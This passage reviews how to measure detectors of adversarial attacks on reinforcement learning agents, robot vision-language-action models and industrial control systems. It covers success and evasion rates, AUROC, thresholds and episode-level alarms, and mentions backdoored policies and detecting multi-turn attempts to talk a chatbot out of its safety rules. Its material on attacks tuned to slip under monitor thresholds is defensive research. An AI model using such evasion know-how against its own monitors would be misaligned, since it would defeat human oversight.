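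Summing the actions over an episode can also mislead. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) compared simulated drives that had no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack, meaning one that led to a collision or traffic violation. In two of three scenarios, the sum of the steering angles did not distinguish the failed attack from the successful one. Left and right turns cancel in the sum, even when the car has left its path.

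Some studies of targeted attacks, which try to bring about a particular outcome, judge success by the outcome rather than the agent's actions. In *RAT* (2024), an attack on a simulated robot arm succeeds if the object ends up within a set distance of a goal position. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the attack tries to lure a game agent into a chosen state over up to 120 steps, and it also succeeds if the agent ends up close to that state. These definitions suit the attacker better than the defender. If the arm drops the object far from the attacker's goal, the attack counts as a failure, even though the drop is still a problem for the operator. Malinin and Gales make the same point about classifiers. A system's designer does not know which wrong answer the attacker wanted, and may regard any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

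The most direct test of harm is to run the same episode twice from the same random seed, with and without the attack, and compare the returns. If the walker's return is 4,000 in the clean run and 3,950 under attack, the attack did little harm, however much it changed the torques. This comparison takes one extra run per episode, but it measures only the effect of the attack as a whole. To find out which steps were responsible, a researcher would have to restore the simulator to each attacked step, apply the perturbation once, and let the agent continue undisturbed. With 500 attacked steps, this takes 500 more partial runs.

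*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in language, measures success over a window of consecutive steps, a compromise between single steps and whole episodes. It subtracts the deviation in the undisturbed run from the deviation under attack, so that ordinary variation does not count as success. An attack succeeds if this excess, averaged over the window, exceeds a threshold. An average over the whole drive could dilute a serious failure that comes late, while a single step could reflect passing noise. This method adds two more arbitrary numbers, the window length and the threshold.

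### Joint measures of success and evasion

So far, success has referred only to the attack's effect on the agent. Malinin and Gales argue that an attack on a deployed system succeeds only if it both affects the output and escapes detection, because an attack that doesn't affect the output is harmless and a detected one gives the operator a chance to respond. They object that the usual detection curve gives a system no credit for attacks that its network resists.

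The *joint success rate* is the number of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector, divided by the number of inputs the attacker tried. The reported figures use the detection threshold at which this rate equals the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. Under iterative attacks with small budgets, the rate exceeded 90% for a standard image classifier. For a Prior Network, which learns to report high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, it peaked at 15% when the training had also included attacked images.

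Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, calculate a similar quantity as a product: the share of attacks that succeed, multiplied by the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. Their detector looks for traces of an attack in the frequency pattern of an image. On CIFAR-10 it gave these results:

| Perturbation budget | Attacks that succeed | Missed by the detector | Product |
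|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

When the budget falls from 1/255 to 0.5/255, the two smallest values, the detector misses twice the share of successful attacks. But so few attacks succeed at 0.5/255 that the product of the success rate and the miss rate halves. The attacker does best at an intermediate budget, where attacks fool the classifier fairly often and also escape detection fairly often.

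Multiplying the attack success rate by the detector's miss rate gives the share of attacks that succeed undetected only if the miss rate is calculated over successful attacks. In the made-up example, 300 of the 1,000 attacks succeed and the detector misses 30 of those, so the joint rate is 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%. Using the miss rate over all 1,000 attacks would give 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5%, which is 4.5 times the correct rate.

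An operator who wants to know how often an attack will succeed undetected needs a joint measure. That measure is a poor way to rank detectors, because it depends on how well the agent resists attacks as well as how well the detector catches them. Even without a detector, an agent on which only 3% of attacks succeed would match the 3% in the example. A study that reports the success rate and the miss rate separately lets readers see which of the two produced the result.

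Two of the studies of control agents also link success with evasion, though neither reports how often attacks achieve both. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* requires a successful attack to hold the agent to a low return, run in real time and evade known detectors. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations tuned to evade their detector were less likely to make the agent choose a worse action. When they searched for the most evasive attack, they therefore accepted only settings that reduced its impact on the agent's performance by at most 10%. Without this limit, the search could have selected a perturbation that evaded detection because it had no effect on the agent.

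### Failed attacks as signs of an intruder

The argument against all these filters is that a failed attack is still an attack, because someone has gained access to the agent's sensors and may succeed a moment later. *Feature Squeezing* calls the detection of failed attempts "useful for detecting attacks early", whereas an alarm on a clean input is always unwanted. Yet the same study leaves failed attempts out of its AUROC on the grounds that the correct verdict on them is unclear.

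The made-up detector shows how much early warning can come from flagging failed attacks. Each attacked step has a 30% chance of changing the action, and the detector flags 40% of the failures. If the steps were independent, the attacker would change an action before any alarm with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), or about 52%. In the other 48% of cases, the alarm would come while the agent was still behaving normally. A detector that never flagged failures could not give this warning. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other, so a detector that misses one failure will probably miss the next, and the benefit would be smaller.

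The value of detecting a failed attack depends on the response to the alarm. An engineer who can disconnect a compromised sensor benefits from every sign of tampering. If the response is only to replace the suspicious observation with an estimate, the alarm gains little, because the agent would have acted correctly anyway. If a car stops at every alarm, an attacker could halt it with perturbations too weak to affect its driving directly.

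None of this justifies counting failed attacks as negatives. Under that rule, the detector in the example has a precision of 0.48, even though 98% of its alarms are for real tampering. Dropping the failures is defensible if the study states how many there were. *Feature Squeezing* takes a more informative approach and reports separate rates for successful attacks, failed attacks and clean cases. Readers who also have the number of cases in each group can use these rates to calculate recall and precision under any of the three rules.

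## Metrics and alarm thresholds

Once researchers have decided which steps count as attacked, they still have to reduce thousands of detector scores to a few numbers. Six summary metrics are common:

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | Whether the errors are missed attacks or false alarms |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall at one threshold | Correct verdicts on clean steps |
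| AUROC | Probability that a random attacked step scores higher than a random clean one | Performance at the threshold an operator would use |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Average precision across all levels of recall | How much of the value is due to the share of attacked steps |
| True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Share of attacks caught for a stated allowance of false alarms | Performance at any other allowance |
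| False-positive rate at 95% true positives | Share of clean steps flagged when the detector catches 95% of attacks | Whether an operator could find that threshold without examples of the attack |

### Accuracy, F1 and the base rate

Accuracy counts attacked and clean cases together, as in the definition used by *RAID* (2020), a study of attack detection for image classifiers. F1 combines precision and recall in a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

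F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Both depend on the *base rate*, the share of all steps that are attacked. Within one attacked episode the base rate is the attack ratio. Over an agent's working life it is probably far lower, because most episodes contain no attack at all. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and judges 10,000 steps:

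| | Half the steps attacked | One step in 100 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when attacks are rare, five out of six alarms are false. Accuracy does not register the change, and in the second column a detector that never raised an alarm would do better, at 0.99. With a share π of attacked steps, precision is:

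precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When one step in 100 is attacked, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05% to bring precision back to 0.95.

Testing a detector on fewer normal cases can raise its F1 without making it any better. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed this on three datasets. Setting aside 5% of the data for testing instead of 20% left fewer normal cases in the test set but the same number of anomalies, and F1 rose. If π is the fraction of steps attacked, a detector that flags every step has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.02 when one step in 100 is attacked, 0.67 when half are and 0.95 when nine in ten are. An F1 of 0.9 in a study that attacks nine in ten steps is therefore worse than the score from flagging every step.

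F1 is also useless for attack-free runs, because recall is undefined when there are no attacks. Xiong and colleagues, whose detector missed few attacks but had a modest F1, report accuracy for those runs instead. In these runs, accuracy equals one minus the false-positive rate.

### Equal AUROC, unequal detectors

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under the curve (AUROC) does not depend on a single choice of threshold or on the base rate of attacks, so it suits comparisons between tests with different attack ratios.

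The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, which is a weakness because few operators could tolerate a rate above 1%. Rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis. The simulated walker takes 125 steps per second, so a false-positive rate of 1% per step means more than one false alarm per second.

Two invented detectors have ROC curves that each consist of two line segments. The curve for detector A runs from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.80) and then to (1, 1). The curve for detector B runs from (0, 0) to (0.21, 1) and then stays flat.

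| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 80% | 5% |
| False-positive rate at 95% true positives | 75% | 20% |

Detector A gives four-fifths of the attacks higher scores than almost any clean step, but does not separate the remaining fifth from normal behaviour. Detector B gives every attack a fairly high score, but about a fifth of the clean steps score just as high. If one step in 100 is attacked and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, about 45% of A's alarms are real, compared with about 5% of B's. An operator who must catch nearly every attack and can cope with many false alarms would prefer B.

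The two fixed-point metrics rank these detectors in opposite order, so a study that reports only one can favour a particular design. Detection rates at two or three low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, would be more informative than either metric alone. Measuring the lowest false-positive rates requires long clean runs, because a detector with a rate of 0.1% raises on average only one false alarm in 1,000 clean steps.

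### The dispute over precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve shows how precision changes as a looser threshold lets the detector catch more attacks. The area under it, often calculated as *average precision*, depends on how rare attacks are, whereas the AUROC does not. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, gives an example with few positive cases in which the same model has an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with one positive per 100 negatives, in which the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is low.

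Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, conclude that precision–recall curves are better than ROC curves when positives are rare. They also point out that the chance level of the area under a precision–recall curve equals the share of positives. It is 0.5 if half the steps are attacked and 0.09 if there are ten clean steps for every attacked one, so an area of 0.5 is no better than chance in the first case but well above it in the second.

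McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that the precision–recall area is superior for rare positives. They derive two formulas that make the areas easy to compare. In both, E is an average over thresholds t placed at the scores of the attacked cases:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

area under precision–recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

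The formula for the area under the precision–recall curve divides the false-alarm rate at each threshold t by the share of all cases, attacked or clean, that raise an alarm at t. This share is small when the threshold is high, so false alarms with very high scores lower the area most, whereas the AUROC weights all ranking errors equally.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a detector ranks eight steps from highest score to lowest as A C A A C A C C, where A is an attacked step and C is a clean one. The AUROC is 0.75 and the average precision is 0.77. Swapping either the second and third steps or the fifth and sixth corrects one error and raises the AUROC to 0.81. Average precision rises to 0.85 with the swap near the top, but only to 0.80 with the lower one.

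McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, not on how rare the positives are. The precision–recall area gives extra weight to high-scoring false alarms, which makes sense if false alarms are very harmful. If missed attacks are the greater danger, the errors to fix are the attacks with low scores, and the precision–recall area gives those the least weight.

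Areas under the precision–recall curve are hard to compare across studies of control agents, because studies attack anything from a few steps to all of them and the chance level changes with the proportion attacked. A reader can use a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate to calculate precision at any base rate, but cannot convert a single area to a different base rate.

### Setting the threshold

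An operator has to choose one threshold before any attack occurs, so the most realistic test sets it using clean data. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of their detector's score during an attack-free run, and raise an alarm when a new score is more than t standard deviations from that mean. They choose t so that a desired share of clean states triggers a false alarm.

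The false-positive rate on new runs will usually differ from the target. *PASA* (2024), a study of attacks on image classifiers, calls an exact match "highly unlikely" and therefore plots the rates its detectors achieved on test images against targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. Some of the difference is due to chance. If researchers set the threshold so that 1% of 1,000 independent clean steps raise an alarm, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Neighbouring steps in an episode resemble each other, which widens this range. A study should therefore report the measured false-positive rate as well as the target.

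Researchers can also use example attacks to set the threshold, for instance by maximising F1 on a separate validation set. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) instead weighs the damage an attack is expected to do before the alarm against the harm from false alarms. These methods are legitimate if the test attacks were not used to choose the threshold. However, a threshold that suits obvious attacks may be too high for subtle ones.

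The false-positive rate at 95% true positives has the same problem, but less visibly. The threshold that gives 95% true positives differs from attack to attack, so a table that lists this rate for six attacks is reporting results at six different thresholds. An operator can set only one threshold, without knowing which attack will occur.

The most flattering option is to try every threshold on the test data and report the best result. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in time series, calls this the "oracle F1":

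F1(oracle) = maximum over all thresholds τ of F1(τ) on the test data

Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data relies on the test labels. If slight wear in the robot's joints since calibration has raised all the scores, the best threshold on the test data rises too, but an operator's threshold would have stayed the same. Arp and colleagues list this practice among ten common pitfalls in security research. They found at least three of the ten in each of the 30 papers they examined, all from leading conferences.

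Chance further inflates the best F1 score when attacks are few. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes a "winner's curse", in which a threshold looks best on one set of data through luck and does worse on new data. Suppose a useless detector gives random scores to 1,000 steps, ten of which were attacked. If an attacked step happens to get the highest score, a threshold just below it yields an F1 of 0.18, about nine times the F1 from flagging every step. The same threshold would almost certainly not do as well in the next test.

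*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) recommends comparing models at their own optimal thresholds as the fairest method. Every detector then gets the same advantage, and a good score function is not ranked low because its threshold was poorly chosen. But this method hides how much harder some detectors are to calibrate than others. The resulting F1 is an upper limit on performance rather than an estimate of what an operator would get.

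*CRAFTIIF* uses the oracle value more sensibly, comparing it with the F1 actually achieved to diagnose poor detection. If the achieved F1 is far below the oracle value, the threshold is poorly chosen. If the oracle value is itself low, no threshold can separate the attacks from normal behaviour well, and the detector needs a different signal.

### A threshold for vision-language-action robots

Wang, Xu and Li (2026) set their threshold without attack data and report both error rates in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They protect vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers typically train these models on recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but the detection problem is the same.

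The attacker places a patterned patch in the camera's view. The patch can mislead robots that the attacker has never had access to, if their models derive from a publicly available one. Wang and colleagues observed that these patches distort the model's perception of the robot itself. Some make the model perceive a phantom robot at the patch, while others suppress the features of the real one.

Their detector compares the robot's position in the image with the position reported by its joint sensors, which they assume the attacker cannot alter:

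1. The joint readings, the robot's known shape and the camera's calibration determine which regions of the image the robot should occupy.
2. The detector compares the model's visual features in each region with typical robot features and typical background features from clean images.
3. It converts these comparisons into weights that add up to 1 and are largest where the model appears to perceive a robot.
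4. The score is the weighted root-mean-square distance between those regions and the nearest region where the robot should be.

The score is low if the model perceives the robot in the right place and rises if it perceives one elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested two models, OpenVLA and π0, on four groups of simulated manipulation tasks. They used eight attacks on OpenVLA and four on π0, including a "phantom" attack that adds a natural-looking robot arm to the image. For each attack and task group they compared 280 attacked images with 280 clean ones. The detector's AUROC, averaged over the task groups, was at least 0.974 for every attack on OpenVLA and at least 0.950 for every attack on π0.

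Five older image-only detectors did well against many of the patches, but on the phantom arm their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. One of them, which measures how unusual an image's features are, slightly outperformed the new detector on π0 for all three patch attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that patches made for π0 are easier to recognise as unusual because they look more irregular.

To set the threshold, they added patches of random noise to clean training images and kept the false-positive rate on these harmless patches below 5%. This teaches the detector to tolerate odd objects in view. The fixed threshold gave these results on attacked images and on clean images without patches:

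| Task group | OpenVLA: true positives | OpenVLA: false positives | π0: true positives | π0: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.8% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 99.5% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| Object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 2.3% | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| **Average** | **97.8%** | **1.7%** | **93.8%** | **0.9%** |

These results are strong, and they are more informative than an AUROC alone because an operator could have set the same threshold. But if only one image in 100 were attacked, about 37% of the alarms for OpenVLA and about half of those for π0 would be real. The false-positive rates apply only to scenes without harmless patches. A poster or a patterned cup might raise more false alarms, since the calibration allowed a rate of up to 5% for noise patches.

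A camera knocked out of position may also trigger the detector. A rotation of three degrees was enough for the detector to distinguish shifted from normal views with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Wang and colleagues present this as a useful extra function, but in a study of attacks, such an alarm would count as false.

### Detection rates without false alarms

Some studies report only the share of attacks that a detector catches. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to show that its new attack is hard to notice. It runs two detectors on 1,000 attacked game states per attack method and defines the detection rate as r = n/m, where n is the number of attacked states caught and m is the number tested. Because the formula includes no clean states, it does not measure false alarms, and a detector that always raises an alarm would score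 100%. If a detector never raised an alarm, the rate would be 0% and every attack would look perfectly stealthy.

The detection rate alone is enough to compare the stealth of several attacks against the same detector at the same threshold, because the false-positive rate is then identical for all of them. The attack with the lowest detection rate is the stealthiest against that detector. But if the false-positive rate is not reported, a low detection rate may only mean that the threshold was too high to catch much.

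### Return with the detector switched on

Operators care more about how well the agent performs after an alarm than about the alarm itself. Researchers can measure this performance by running the agent with and without the detector and its countermeasure, both under attack and in clean conditions. The return lost to false alarms is the amount by which the agent's return drops in clean runs when the detector is switched on.

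Wang and colleagues carried out this comparison with task success in place of return. After an alarm, their defence makes the model ignore the image regions that contribute most to the suspicious score. The table shows OpenVLA's success rates, with 100 episodes per task group, under an attack called UADA that pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
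|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 78% | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| No attack, defence on | 79% | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| UADA, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UADA, defence on | 69% | 75% | 68% | 45% |

In clean conditions, OpenVLA completed 272 of 400 episodes both with and without the defence. The corresponding figures for π0 were 367 and 368. False alarms therefore had little or no effect on completion here, although 400 episodes are too few to rule out a drop of a few percentage points. The mild response to an alarm probably helps to limit the effect.

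In Wang and colleagues' trials on a real robot arm, the defence detected the attack in all 20 trials. The robot completed its task in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 when attacked without the defence and 19 of 20 with neither attack nor defence. They report no attack-free trials of the real robot with the defence switched on, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the detection rate.

Whether a defence is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. If it lowers the return by c points in a clean episode and raises it by s points in an attacked one, it improves the average return when the share of attacked episodes exceeds c/(c + s). The defence by Xiong and colleagues raised one walker's return under attack by 3,254 points. If false alarms lowered the return by a hypothetical 50 points per clean episode, the defence would improve the average return once more than about 1.5%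 of episodes were attacked.

Return cannot replace detection metrics, because it also depends on the agent and the countermeasure, and it reflects only the attacks the researchers tried.

### Damage from undetected attacks

Some attackers of industrial control systems can adjust a false reading until it no longer raises an alarm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue that ROC curves are the wrong tool for evaluating detectors against such attackers. A ROC curve is computed from the same attacks at every threshold, but these attackers design a new attack for each threshold. The true-positive rate is therefore zero by definition for any detector.

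Detectors can also be compared on a plot whose horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, estimated by dividing the length of an attack-free run by the number of alarms in it. The vertical axis shows the most damage per unit of time that an attacker can do without raising an alarm. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the one that permits less damage is better.

The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than the false alarm rate per decision, especially for systems that make many decisions per second. For the walker, one false alarm per hour means about one in 450,000 steps. Some detectors also collect more evidence before deciding, so there is no fixed number of decisions from which to calculate a rate.

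Urbina and colleagues used the plot to compare two types of test. Both start from the *residual*, the gap r between a predicted and a received sensor reading. A *stateless* test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold τ. A *stateful* test adds up the residuals over time, for example with the cumulative sum:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The small allowance δ keeps the sum S near zero in normal operation, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds its own threshold. An attacker can evade a stateless test while falsifying the reading by up to τ at every step. The stateful test reduces this limit to δ per step once S has reached its threshold.

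One experiment compared the stateless and stateful tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker made a tank's level sensor report too little water, so that the inlet valve stayed open too long. The valve closes at a reported level of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needed an error of 0.3 metres. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented spills with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That estimate is rough because the attack-free run lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three false alarms at that rate.

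A perfect detection rate can be misleading. In another part of the plant, which controls the water's acidity, a simple model with a stateful test detected every attack in the initial trials, but it did not stop a stealthy attacker from making the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. More detailed models slowed that attacker down, and the best one increased the time needed from less than three minutes to more than five.

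*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) tunes its detector by choosing the mean time between false alarms. It proposes changing this setting at random each period, so that the threshold sometimes limits false alarms and sometimes the damage from stealthy attacks.

The plot would be easy to adapt to reinforcement learning agents. Urbina and colleagues allow any measure of harm on the vertical axis, so for the walker it could be the return lost to the most harmful attack that stays below the threshold. That attack is difficult to find, however, and a search that misses it would make the detector look safer than it is.

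Urbina and colleagues rate simulation as the best setting for measuring attack damage, because no real equipment can break, but the worst for measuring false alarms. Simulated sensors rarely reproduce all the noise, wear and unusual events of a real plant. Most detectors for control agents have been tested only in simulation, so their published false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be on real machines.

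## Judging single steps or whole episodes

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate may rarely raise false alarms or raise too many to be useful, depending on whether the rate is measured per time step or per episode. A per-step rate of 1% means an average of five false alarms in a clean episode of 500 steps, while a per-episode rate of 1% means that an average of one in 100 clean episodes is flagged. The choice of unit affects detection rates just as strongly.

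### Combining step scores into one verdict

A *step-level* verdict applies to a single time step, a *window-level* verdict to a fixed number of consecutive steps, and an *episode-level* verdict to a whole run. Most detectors compute a score at every step, so a verdict on anything longer requires a rule for combining scores:

- **Any alarm.** The episode counts as attacked if the score exceeds the threshold at one step or more.
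- **Maximum score.** The highest step score becomes the score of the episode. With a fixed threshold this gives the same verdicts as the any-alarm rule, but researchers can also use it to calculate an episode-level AUROC.
- **k alarms in a window.** The detector reports an attack only if, for example, three of ten consecutive steps exceed the threshold.
- **Running sum.** The detector adds up the scores over time, as in the stateful test on the water treatment plant, and reports an attack when the sum passes a limit.

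*SafeDream* (2026) uses a running sum of scores to detect users who try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules over several turns. No other rule detects attacks sooner for the same frequency of false alarms, but this result assumes that the score distributions with and without an attack are known. The allowance subtracted at each step matters more in long runs. *SafeDream* sets it to the average score in harmless conversations, which is adequate for a few turns. Over many steps, the sum drifts upward even without an attack, because it cannot fall below zero and so random ups and downs no longer cancel. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the sum averages about 25 after 1,000 clean steps. A detector for the walker would therefore need an allowance above the clean average.

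### From step rates to episode rates

Suppose each clean step has a probability α of raising a false alarm, and the steps are independent. The probability that one step stays silent is 1 − α, and the probability that all T steps stay silent is (1 − α)^T. Under the any-alarm rule, the false-positive rate of a clean episode is therefore:

episode false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − α)^T

| False-positive rate per step | Per episode of 500 steps | Per episode of 1,000 steps |
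|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

A detector that wrongly flags one step in a hundred will flag almost every clean 500-step episode. To wrongly flag only 5% of these episodes, its per-step false alarm rate α has to be about 0.0001, or one step in 10,000.

The same formula makes a weak detector look strong when applied to correct detections. If an attacker disturbs 50 steps and the detector has a 10% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one in 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% of attacked episodes. With α = 0.0001, this detector has a step-level F1 of about 0.18, because it misses nine in ten attacked steps. Its episode-level F1 is about 0.97 when there are equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes.

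A window rule removes isolated false alarms. With α = 0.01 and a requirement of three alarms within ten steps, fewer than 2% of clean 500-step episodes raise an alarm, compared with 99.3% under the any-alarm rule. The window rule also misses more attacked episodes, and how many it misses depends on when the attacks occur. A detector that catches 10% of attacked steps finds roughly half the attacked episodes if the 50 attacked steps form one block, but only about one in ten if they are scattered at random, because three detections then rarely fall within ten steps.

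### Correlated scores

Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring observations resemble each other. If the walker stumbles for 25 steps, a detector may raise 25 false alarms in a row. This clustering leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged, but fewer episodes contain any. With α = 0.01 and false alarms in clusters of 25, a 500-step episode has an average of 0.2 clusters, and about 18% of clean episodes contain a false alarm, compared with 99.3% if the scores were independent.

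Correlation between steps lowers the episode-level detection rate too. A detector that flags 10% of attacked steps will flag five out of 50 on average. If flagged steps come in clusters of 25, it detects about 18% of attacked episodes, compared with 99.5% if the steps were independent. If all 50 scores are identical, it detects 10%.

The episode false-positive rate cannot exceed T · α, whatever the correlation between steps. A step rate of 0.0001 therefore keeps the episode rate within 5% over 500 steps, though it may be stricter than necessary. Researchers can avoid relying on this bound by recording the highest score in each clean calibration run and setting the threshold from those maxima. If the threshold is the largest of n maxima, a new clean run exceeds it with a probability of about 1/(n + 1). A target of 5% then requires 19 clean runs, and a target of 1% requires 99, however many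 steps each run contains.

An operator can also collect evidence over several episodes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that uses one yes-or-no safety outcome per episode, which could be a detector's alarm. Suppose that at most 5% of clean episodes raise an alarm, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 50%. The operator multiplies together a factor of 0.50/0.05 = 10 for each episode with an alarm and 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 for each episode without one. If the operator acts once the product reaches 20, the chance of ever acting on a clean series is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the episodes are not independent, as long as the chance of a false alarm never rises above 5%, whatever happened in earlier episodes.

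### AD³, an episode-level detector

AD³, the detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, is short for Action Distribution Divergence Detector. It is based on the idea that an agent's successive actions follow a habitual pattern, which an attack disrupts. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays 12 clean episodes. AD³ records how often each action follows each other action, which gives the probability of the next action given the current one.
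2. The agent plays another 24 clean episodes. At each step, AD³ compares the action pattern of the episode so far with the learned pattern and calculates their Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. A high percentile of these divergences, between the 90th and the 100th depending on the game and agent, becomes the threshold.
4. In use, AD³ waits for a warm-up period and then computes the divergence at every step. It raises an alarm when the divergence has stayed above the threshold for most of a window.

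The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current probabilities p and the learned ones q is Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two match. Suppose that after moving up, a Pong agent normally moves up again 90% of the time and down 10% of the time. If an attack changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

The warm-up is necessary because early estimates are unreliable. After five moves, a clean agent has an 8% chance of having chosen "down" at least 40% of the time. In Pong, the warm-up lasts 400 steps and the window covers 200, so AD³ can raise its first alarm only after roughly 600 steps, or about 40 seconds of play at 15 decisions per second.

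AD³'s developers tested it on three games, with three agents and five attacks for each game, all with an attack budget of 0.01. Precision and recall were perfect in all 15 Pong set-ups and in 12 of the 15 Freeway set-ups. In the other three Freeway set-ups, precision was perfect but recall was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, because the attacks changed too few actions.

Breakout was harder because an attacked agent soon loses the ball, and some attacked episodes lasted only 112 steps. The Pong settings would never have produced an alarm in such a short episode. The developers shortened the warm-up to 60 steps and the window to 40 for Breakout, but the action pattern has often not settled by then, and clean episodes also get high anomaly scores. For the DQN agent, precision was 0.7 against four of the attacks, or about four false alarms for every ten correct ones. Precision and recall were both 0.2 against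 the fifth attack. Results for the A2C agent were nearly perfect. In their slides for *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations*, the developers call AD³ "not effective in Breakout" and mention a high false-positive rate for the other two agents.

Even the perfect scores may overstate how well detection works. Each recall comes from only ten episodes, and a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as 74%. The developers also chose the percentile, warm-up and window separately for each game and agent by searching for the best F1. They do not say whether they ran this search on the test episodes. If they did, the results are best-case figures, like the oracle F1.

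AD³ is also meant for attacks that continue throughout an episode. An attacker who strikes only now and then disturbs the action pattern less.

The comparison of AD³ with the 2017 detector in Pong used a *losing rate*, the share of games in which the computer opponent is first to score 21 points. A game in which AD³ raises an alarm does not count as a loss, because the agent is assumed to be able to suspend or forfeit it. Under all five attacks, the losing rate was zero with AD³ and 100% without a defence.

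An alarm just before the final point counts as much on this measure as one in the first minute. A detector that raised an alarm in every game would have a losing rate of zero, but it would stop games the agent was about to win. AD³'s perfect precision in Pong suggests that it did not do this. For a less precise detector, the losing rate would be misleading unless it was reported with the share of clean games the detector stopped.

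### PolicyGuard, a step-level detector

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, judges each step as it happens, using the episode's history up to that point. It looks for planted backdoors, so its results do not show how well it would detect altered sensor readings.

PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Guo and Huang train it to predict the final reward from the observations and actions in 20,000 clean episodes. Its predictions are uncertain for behaviour unlike anything in the training data, and PolicyGuard uses this uncertainty as the detector score.

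PolicyGuard's model takes a complete episode as input, but at step t the rest of the episode has not happened yet. PolicyGuard therefore creates artificial episodes by attaching endings from recorded runs to the history so far. It calculates the uncertainty at step t for each one and averages the middle half of the values. Detection was best with more than 64 artificial episodes and noticeably worse with fewer.

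The average AUROC was 0.856 over three Atari games with trigger patches and 0.859 over four two-player games in which an opponent's movements trigger the backdoor. SHINE, an earlier detector, scored lower on both sets of games, averaging 0.819 and 0.796, even though it identifies the infected steps only once it has the complete episode.

Guo and Huang test detection on only the first four steps after each trigger. They had observed that a triggered agent usually fails only after at least seven bad steps in a row in the Atari games, and ten in the two-player games. A detector that succeeds in their test therefore catches the attack while an operator could still intervene. Including later steps, when the agent is already visibly failing, might have raised the score without making the detector more useful.

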